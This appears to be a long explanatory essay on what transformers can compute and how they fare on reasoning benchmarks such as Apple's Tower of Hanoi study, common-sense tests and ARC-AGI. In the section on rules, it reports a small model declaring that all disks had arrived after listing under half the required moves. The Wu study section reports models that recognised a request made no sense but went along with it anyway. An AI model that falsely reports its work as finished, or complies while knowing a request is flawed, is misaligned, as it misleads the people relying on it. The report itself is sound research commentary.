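### Prediction, intervention and reward

A model that predicts familiar cases well can still fail to predict the effects of an intervention, because several models may fit those cases equally well. Suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass. Someone who had fitted an ellipse to the earth's past positions would predict another year on the same path. Someone who knew Newton's law would halve the force and find that a planet on a circular orbit would just escape. Both methods would fit any record of undisturbed orbits equally well, however long it was. The championship games had the same weakness, because replacing a few moves led to boards where the experts' habits were no longer a guide.

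The orbit and Othello networks learned by prediction, without any reward for acting, so they are evidence about what pretraining can produce. RL tests success under intervention more directly, because an agent that misjudges the effect of a move loses reward when it makes that move. A network that predicts other players' games may never be tested this way. But RL only tests the actions an agent tries, in the environments where it trains and for the goals that earn reward. Developers would have to vary both the environments and the goals to come close to the conditions of the theorems.

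RLVR on mathematics problems takes place within a narrow world, since the model acts only on its own text and the only uncertain outcome is the checker's verdict. Predicting that verdict may require a lot of mathematics, or a good understanding of what a piece of code will do, but not knowledge of lawns or planets. Agents that operate websites or laboratory equipment receive results from outside their own text, and training them on a wide range of such tasks would do more to encourage learning how the world responds. In principle, researchers could check what these agents have learned by offering them pairs of goals and noting where their choices change, but Richens and colleagues have so far tried this only in an environment with 20 states.

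## Tower of Hanoi and the limits on what a transformer can compute

An agent with a good model of the world still has to work out what follows from it, often over many steps. Sans holds that transformers cannot do this because they have no mechanism for logical inference. Theorists have established that what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters depends heavily on how much it may write before it answers. These results do not settle what trained models can do. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of leading models fell to zero on longer versions of simple puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Researchers still disagree about whether the models failed to reason or only failed to carry out a long calculation without a mistake.

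### Layers and sequential steps

Suppose five objects stand in a row and we have a long list of swaps, such as "swap the first and the third, then the second and the fifth". To find where each object ends up, a person would go down the list and update the row after each swap. Each swap applies to the row that the previous one left, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps, one after another.

A transformer processes every position in the text at the same time. In each layer, it updates each position with a small calculation that uses information from other positions. A network with 60 layers can therefore do an enormous number of calculations in parallel, but only 60 rounds of them in sequence before it produces a token.

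Combining swaps in pairs reduces the number of rounds. Any two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the row, so one round can turn 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, another can turn those into 250, and ten rounds are enough for the whole list. But every doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list will need more rounds than any fixed number of layers can provide. Only a method that merges any number of rearrangements in a fixed number of rounds would avoid this. Such methods exist for four objects, but nobody has found one for five, and most theorists believe there is none.

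The difficulty disappears if the network can write out the row after each swap, because every new row is one simple step from the last. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes an experiment in which transformers had to combine series of rearrangements of five objects. Only those that wrote out the partial results did well.

### What a transformer can compute in principle

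To make this exact, theorists compare transformers with circuits, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A circuit passes bits through gates. A NOT gate reverses a bit, AND and OR gates combine bits, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input. The total number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some power of n, such as n³. Even with these limits, the circuits can multiply and sort numbers.

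Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much more it can solve when it writes intermediate steps before answering.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
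| About log n | Few more, if any |
| About n | Also the swapping problem, and others that need a fixed amount of memory |
| Up to any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length. It includes a basic form of logical deduction, which involves working out everything that follows from a set of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C" and checking for a contradiction. A transformer that answers immediately almost certainly cannot do this for inputs of every length, but one that first writes out enough intermediate steps can.

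The proof uses the written tokens as the memory of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step, including the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's position, then looks up what was written the last time the head was there. A calculation of t steps therefore takes about t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can use roughly t² + n² steps to simulate a transformer that writes t tokens, so a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can't solve problems outside P.

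These results concern idealised transformers. The limits are proved for models whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also require attention that spreads evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. In addition, no position can attend to itself, and the model needs a slightly more flexible way of rescaling numbers between layers. Commercial models have fixed precision and a maximum text length, so the theorems describe them only approximately. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, although nearly everyone in the field believes it.

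Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can simulate any Turing machine if they can write as much as they need. They also place transformers that write only about log n tokens within TC0, which Merrill and Sabharwal had left open. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers, which run through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing tokens, can match a written chain with the same number of rounds, and do more when there are only about log n rounds. They can do more because, as with the swaps, a looped transformer can merge all the pairs at once in every round, while a chain of thought grows by one token at a time. This lends some support to Silver and Sutton's view that human language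 is not the best medium for a machine's computation.

The proofs construct the parameters by hand, so these theorems, like Silver and Sutton's universality claim, concern what is possible and not what pretraining or RL will find. Kolaitis and Sengupta regard the link to trained models as a central open problem. The theorems do refute the claim that transformers cannot carry out logical inference, at least when they can write intermediate steps.

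These limits also suggest one way training on reward could add a real ability. RL often lengthens a model's chain of thought, which allows more sequential steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected to argue that one long chain can be as effective as exponentially many short ones. On problems like this, hundreds of short attempts by a base model may not match a single long one.

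### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules, and wrote programs to check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
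| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given order, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

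The main comparisons were between two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Only one model in each pair had been trained to write long chains of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended thinking did as well as the thinking versions or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking versions were clearly ahead, even when the others spent the same number of tokens on several attempts. On MATH-500, those extra attempts had closed the gap. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both versions fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks.

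The thinking models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter, even though the models were well below their output limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a basic limit on how well such models can use extra computation.

They then put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. Following a method should be much easier than finding one, yet the models failed at about the same size as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping, but there the method was to try each legal move and back up when stuck. The model still had to search for the solution, so this result is weak evidence of whether models can follow a known one. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for both puzzles. It supplies the optimal strategy and has the model write the new position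 after every move, which separates a wrong choice of move from a mistake about where the pieces are.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and sometimes got more than 100 moves right with ten disks. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it typically broke a rule by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the larger river puzzles. If so, familiarity matters more than the length of the solution, and that is a reason to doubt that the models had learned a general way of planning.

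### The arithmetic of a long solution

To move a stack of n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and ten disks need 1,023.

As in the twenty-step chain, if errors are independent and each move is correct with probability p, the chance of getting all m moves right is pᵐ.

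| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves can clearly play the game, but it would fail almost two thirds of the time with ten disks, because the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves. Cutting its error rate to a tenth would let it complete solutions about ten times as long with the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues more generally that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

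This simple formula does not fit Apple's results. With eight disks, the first error typically came after 40 or 50 moves. A constant error rate of about one in 45 would make half of all five-disk attempts fail, yet Claude hardly ever failed on those. So each move must be more likely to go wrong in a bigger puzzle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports a similar effect in models that had been given both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Their accuracy per step fell as they took more steps, partly because models make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but thinking before answering reduced it.

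Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. To carry out one step of a long repetitive task, a model has to attend to a few tokens and ignore many similar ones. It does this slightly imprecisely, and the small errors build up over the text. Once their sum passes a threshold, the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

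1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is above 99.9 per cent at a length of 30, 63 per cent at 100, 11 per cent at 300 and 1 per cent at 1,000. A model can therefore go from almost always succeeding to almost always failing without changing its method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled ten disks at random to rule out memorised solutions and gave the model a rule for choosing which disk to move. The move number is written in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, identifies the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fit the decline well. The limit on layers cannot be the cause, because each choice takes only a short calculation.

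A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many declines, and Raju and Netrapalli found that a version with a different exponent fitted about as well. Their experiment with digit labels is more persuasive. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place value before multiplying, it was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The labels make it easier to attend to the right digit without adding anything to the rule for multiplication.

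Their formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition of long numbers. The formula worked again after they made the model add digit by digit. They suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it had no single general rule for addition, and noise alone does not explain its errors.

### Replies to Apple

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Claude Opus. Its most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them when they revised their paper in November, but most of the models had failed even with three pairs, which is solvable.

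Lawsen also argued that models ran out of space. His first version put the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that the model repeats the whole list of moves at every step. But at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, so a lack of space cannot explain failures at eight, where the list takes about 2,600 tokens. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures and some of the fall in effort. But Apple's programs found illegal moves long before the end of the solutions, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that similar models never cut their answers short in its Hanoi test.

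Another possible cause is chance, because models normally pick each token partly at random. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. The model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness had helped slightly. This result does not rule out the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise inside the network before it picks a token.

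Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. The models could evidently state the method, but the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have recalled the solution. Shojaee and colleagues make this objection in their revised paper. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in an exam meant to test understanding of integration.

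Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested a less familiar puzzle, in which pairs must cross a river by boat. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini could not take five pairs across in a boat for three, and in some attempts it declared the puzzle "logically impossible". When it could run Python code, it solved that puzzle by searching through the possible positions. It also took 20 pairs across in a boat for four. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it tried another strategy and checked that too. GPT-4o, which lacks o4-mini's training in long reasoning, also had Python but carried out a flawed plan without detecting the flaw.

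The 20-pair result comes from a few recorded conversations, so it shows what o4-mini can do, but not how often it does it. The result still weakens Apple's comparison with the exam. GPT-4o's failure shows that the code could not supply the right strategy, and o4-mini had to recognise that its first plan was wrong, although it needed the simulation to do so.

### Newer models, with and without tools

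In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty and required them to write out each solution in full. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent, and these two did much better on River Crossing than the rest. All the models still failed at some level of most puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi.

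The puzzle closest to formal deduction was Boolean satisfiability, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. If the conditions are "A or B", "not A, or B" and "not B, or C", then B must be true whatever A is, so C must be true too. GPT-5 Pro solved these puzzles at every level up to the sixth, while most of the other models began to fail at the third. This is an incomplete test of deduction, because a model can find an answer by guessing and checking and never has to prove that no answer exists. GPT-5 Pro did best on these logic puzzles but failed a level of Hanoi that two other models passed, so failure at Hanoi is a poor sign of how well a model handles logical conditions.

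Models did worst on Sudoku, where only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved any puzzles, and only at the easiest level. Utsho and colleagues rejected every answer that broke the required format, which may explain some of these failures. They argue that a model with a genuine method should get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, and that a sudden collapse suggests shallow rules of thumb. Raju and Netrapalli's formula gives a counterexample, a correct method whose accuracy falls steeply because of a little noise.

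*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a logic task that a model is very unlikely to have seen. A hidden formula has many terms, each of which is 1 only if certain input bits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of the active terms are 1. Given the terms found so far and examples of inputs and outputs, the model has to find the next term.

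1. For each example, work out which of the known terms equal 1.
2. If an odd number of them do, reverse the output. This removes their effect and leaves the value of the missing term.
3. Find the group of input bits that are all 1 in exactly the examples where that value is 1.

The known terms and the examples are of little or no use separately, so shortcuts rarely work. Koplow and colleagues always supplied the correct earlier terms, so a model could fail only because the calculation for the next term had become too long, not because of its own previous mistakes.

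Without tools, the models' accuracy in finding the next term collapsed as the number of known terms grew, and it collapsed sooner for small models than for frontier models. Neither kind showed this collapse when it could write and run programs. The information and the method are the same at every depth, so the models mainly lacked a reliable way to carry out the calculation. Unlike the Hanoi program, the code for this task is unlikely to be a textbook exercise, so their success with tools is better evidence that the models understood the problem.

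### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

A single run can contain both kinds of failure. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt at seven disks by Qwen3-4B, a small model that answered without a long chain of thought. Its first 22 moves were correct. On the 23rd, it tried to move the fifth disk from the first peg, which that disk had left seven moves earlier, so it had lost track of the position. The move also broke the rule that the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn. The model then listed 40 more moves and stated that all the disks had arrived, although it had listed fewer than half of the 127 moves required.

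River Crossing provides stronger evidence of trouble with rules, since its solutions are short. In one chain of thought that Apple printed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent two actors across together while both agents stayed behind. That is allowed, because neither actor is with anyone else's agent. The model could state the condition correctly, but it misapplied it to this simple case and treated the move as a problem. Accumulated noise is an unlikely cause, because the error did not follow a long series of steps.

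Models fail on long Hanoi solutions and long formulas mostly because they make mistakes in carrying out the steps. These mistakes matter in any task where one slip ruins the result. They also count against the models by the standard that reasoning should survive changes in a problem, since a larger puzzle has the same rules. But they do not show that a model has no grasp of the rule, any more than a wrong digit in a page of long division shows that a pupil cannot divide. A program can carry out the steps once the model has stated them correctly, but it cannot do much to help if the model has misunderstood the condition.

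People make similar mistakes, though none of these studies measured how often. Gary Marcus, who sided with Apple in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, concedes that many people go wrong with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers for exactly such jobs, and that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with an AI program in 1957. That argument also favors the models, which can write a program to solve the puzzle. A person who has to recite all 255 moves from memory has a harder task than a model, because the model's earlier moves remain in its text. The fairer comparison is with someone who may write down the position after every move. That person might get bored and make a slip, but would have little reason to move a disk from a peg it had already left.

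## Everyday common sense and unfamiliar puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi comes with all its rules, and the hard part is following them for hundreds of moves. Many everyday questions take only a step or two to answer but depend on a fact that nobody mentions. For example, someone who asks how to get to a car wash doesn't say that they need to bring the car. Sans says transformers lack common sense, and RLVR cannot easily teach it, because few everyday questions have answers that a program can check. Common sense is also hard to test, because a model can often reach the expected answer without it.

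### Pronouns that depend on knowledge of the world

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces it to an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If we change "feared" to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know why a council might refuse a permit.

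Levesque tried to exclude sentences that could be solved from a simpler clue. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is unsuitable because pills cannot be pregnant, and so is a sentence about a racing car going "fast", because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that followed a simple rule, such as picking the nearest noun, would be right only half the time.

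No program did much better than chance in a 2016 contest. In May 2019, Kocijan and others used a pretrained language model to score 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November, another team had reached 90.1 per cent.

Several people who built the test helped write Kocijan and colleagues' history, and they do not think this result shows common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned them in 2011 that people would find clever brute-force methods for this one type of sentence. Their rules were also hard to enforce. Two words may appear together often enough to give an answer away in some collections of text but not in others, and a network trained on much of the web may have learned associations that the test's makers never noticed. Most of the sentences had also been online for years. A model that scores 90 per cent may have real knowledge of councils and permits, but the test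 therefore cannot confirm it.

### School arithmetic with an irrelevant remark

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned problems from the school arithmetic test GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed. They fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

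In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Nearly every number matters in school problems, so a model can do well on them by using every number it reads. These models did not meet the standard that reasoning should survive changes in wording, but they all date from 2024 or earlier.

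### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin asked four chat assistants whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models several times each, and only five answered correctly every time, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

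Li and colleagues examined how the distance affects the answer. For seven open models, they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model understood the problem, its preference for driving to the car wash would not depend on the distance. In all seven models it did. Their scores for the car wash followed

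s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ,

where δ is a roughly constant negative number. The purpose of the trip pushed the models towards driving, but a short distance still pulled them towards walking. Six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres, and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving at every distance, but for a poor reason, a general leaning towards driving. Even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, it only weakly preferred walking, with s at 0.9, or about a 71 per cent chance of choosing "walk" over "drive". The car wash lowered s by about 2.5, cutting that chance to roughly 17 per cent.

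In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and stopped when he saw the questioner relax. His answers were right as long as the questioner knew them, so exposing the trick required questions whose answers the questioner did not know, rather than harder sums.

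The experiment with distances required the models to answer at once, so it gives little evidence of how they would answer after writing out their reasoning.

### Changing one word

Researchers can test whether a model takes the unstated fact into account by removing it and seeing if the answer changes. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions on this principle, which is close to Levesque's. The questions in one pair differ only in whether an object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the right action for each question.

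The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the more cautious action, such as driving. The last column is the difference between the first two, calculated before rounding. A model that always chose the cautious action would score 100 per cent in the first column but 0 in the last.

| | When the unstated fact applied | When it did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
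| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would beat people if we counted only the first column. But in 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the cautious action in both versions. All ten models made this error more often than the car-wash error. The human score is somewhat inflated, because questions were kept in the test based on agreement among the same raters. Even so, the best model is about as good as people at this task, which would be hard to explain if it had no common sense at all.

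Questions like the original, that require an object to be at the destination, remained difficult. In a larger and looser set of questions, 14 models averaged 61.5 per cent on this type and 82 to 93 per cent on the other types.

### Questions designed to trap models

Models did much worse on the 1,145 requests in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which cannot work as stated. A user might ask for help carrying water with a slotted spoon, or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and include numbers that make the request look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to give a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 per cent. MiniMax-M2.7 passed in 8.8 per cent of cases.

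Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong reasoning model had failed, so they warn that the scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The test also contains no matching requests that do make sense, so a model that objected to everything could do well on it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was slightly more selective than people on the paired questions, passed only 14.4 per cent of these. The most likely explanation is that the paired test listed the right action as one of two options, whereas here the model had to raise the objection unprompted while the user was asking for something else. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem in 44 per cent of cases but went along with the request anyway. Models that had gone along with a request could often supply the relevant fact when the researchers later asked about it without the misleading task.

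The wording around a question can have just as large an effect. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. With the same structure inside a longer prompt from a commercial product, it was right in 0 or 6 of 20 attempts, depending on the version. So the model had the knowledge but did not use it reliably, much as base models can occasionally solve an AIME problem.

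Wu and colleagues suggest in passing that methods such as GRPO made models better at using the conditions in a question, and so more likely to be distracted by irrelevant ones. If so, reward training would be a partial cause, but it is unlikely to be the main one, since some of the models that subtracted the small kiwis date from before RLVR became common.

### Grid puzzles made to resist memorisation

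Common-sense questions are about familiar things, so a model's training data may contain something similar. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to avoid this problem. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he wrote puzzles that require no language and almost no knowledge beyond ideas such as object, shape and inside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

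A simple puzzle in this style might go as follows.

1. In the first example, a green ring, three cells by three, surrounds one black cell. In the output that cell is yellow. At least three rules fit: paint the middle of every green shape, paint any black cell with green on its left and right, or paint black cells that green completely encloses.
2. The second example also contains a ring with its top middle cell missing, like a cup. The output leaves the cup unchanged. The first two rules would have painted its middle cell, so only the third survives.
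3. The test grid contains a large, crooked green loop around five black cells, and another loop with a gap. The solver should paint the five cells yellow and change nothing else.

Without the cup, a solver using either wrong rule would get full marks on any grid of small closed rings. Mitchell worries that a solver can get the right answer from an unintended rule, and ruling that out requires good examples and test grids.

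People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on one in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in March 2025, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual contest. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, but the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, still scored 91.25 per cent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

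Given this progress, Chollet and the Foundation accept that models which reason before answering can adapt to new tasks to some degree. They write that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 and could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. The comparison suggests that later training adds something, though a base model might solve many more puzzles if it had a thousand attempts at each.

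*ARC-AGI-3* also concludes that a model can memorise at a higher level. Nobody can memorise the hidden puzzles, but a developer can have a model invent millions of similar ones, check the solutions with a program and train on those that work. A new puzzle will then resemble something from training. As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not name the test, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the colour code the puzzles use. This shows that the model had seen such puzzles in training, but not how much they helped. Faisal reports that a contest entry with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A network of that size has little room for broad knowledge, so practice on the format can evidently raise scores considerably.

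### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the puzzles are small computer games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. People finish most games in a few minutes.

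This lets players intervene and observe the result, which the tests of causal reasoning did not allow. The scoring also penalizes blind trial and error, because it compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number taken by a person seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100 per cent means matching or beating people on every level.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 per cent in March. In early July it was 7.78 per cent, set by GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9 per cent on unpublished games and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

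The September result depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which the software compresses when it gets too long.

| Model and date of score | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
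| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000, while its run at medium effort cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6 per cent. Higher effort cost less because the model needed fewer moves.

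### How much of the score belongs to the model?

OpenAI had complained about the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring below 8 per cent. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. Once GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

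The Foundation replies that a truly general system should not need outside help with a new task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is a fair objection to some harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose the method for the models, which was to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. By their own measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the published games with the harness and 13 per cent without it, though they replayed any game that went badly and kept the better score.

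The objection is much weaker against the provider adapter. Memory of one's own reasoning gives a player no information about the game, and a person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also do badly. With both harnesses, nobody told GPT-6 Astra how to represent the games. ARC Prize observed that the model turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. This is the clearest case so far of a trained model devising its own representation of a problem, which Roitblat considers necessary for general intelligence, although people had already divided the game worlds into cells and turns.

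The Foundation's worry about practice on similar puzzles applies to the games too. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after their format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and found a far smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it cannot have inferred them from the results of its actions. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of the Foundation replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that some of the gain was general. With so few games, the bad result could be a lapse or a sign that Opus 5 relied on practice with similar puzzles. The later scores near 100 per cent could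 also reflect such practice.

Reward's contribution is also hard to determine. The Decoder considers RL a plausible cause of Opus 5's gains, but Anthropic has not explained them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives a more open account of a contest system built on a freely available Qwen model. The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. It learned during play only through its own text and the files it kept of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. One of the selected entries used an RL-trained version of the model, but Frieder credits the results to many choices together rather than to any single component.

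The Foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, on what it calls the invention gap. Faisal says the tasks will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. The two may be hard to tell apart. The shortcuts that RL produced in the letter grammar combined known rules, yet they solved problems that the model could not solve before.

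## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

GPT-6 Astra did far better at ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so the text a model writes for itself can help it. But that text can help without describing how the model reached its answer. The third standard for reasoning requires the steps to produce the answer, and testing this means treating three questions separately.

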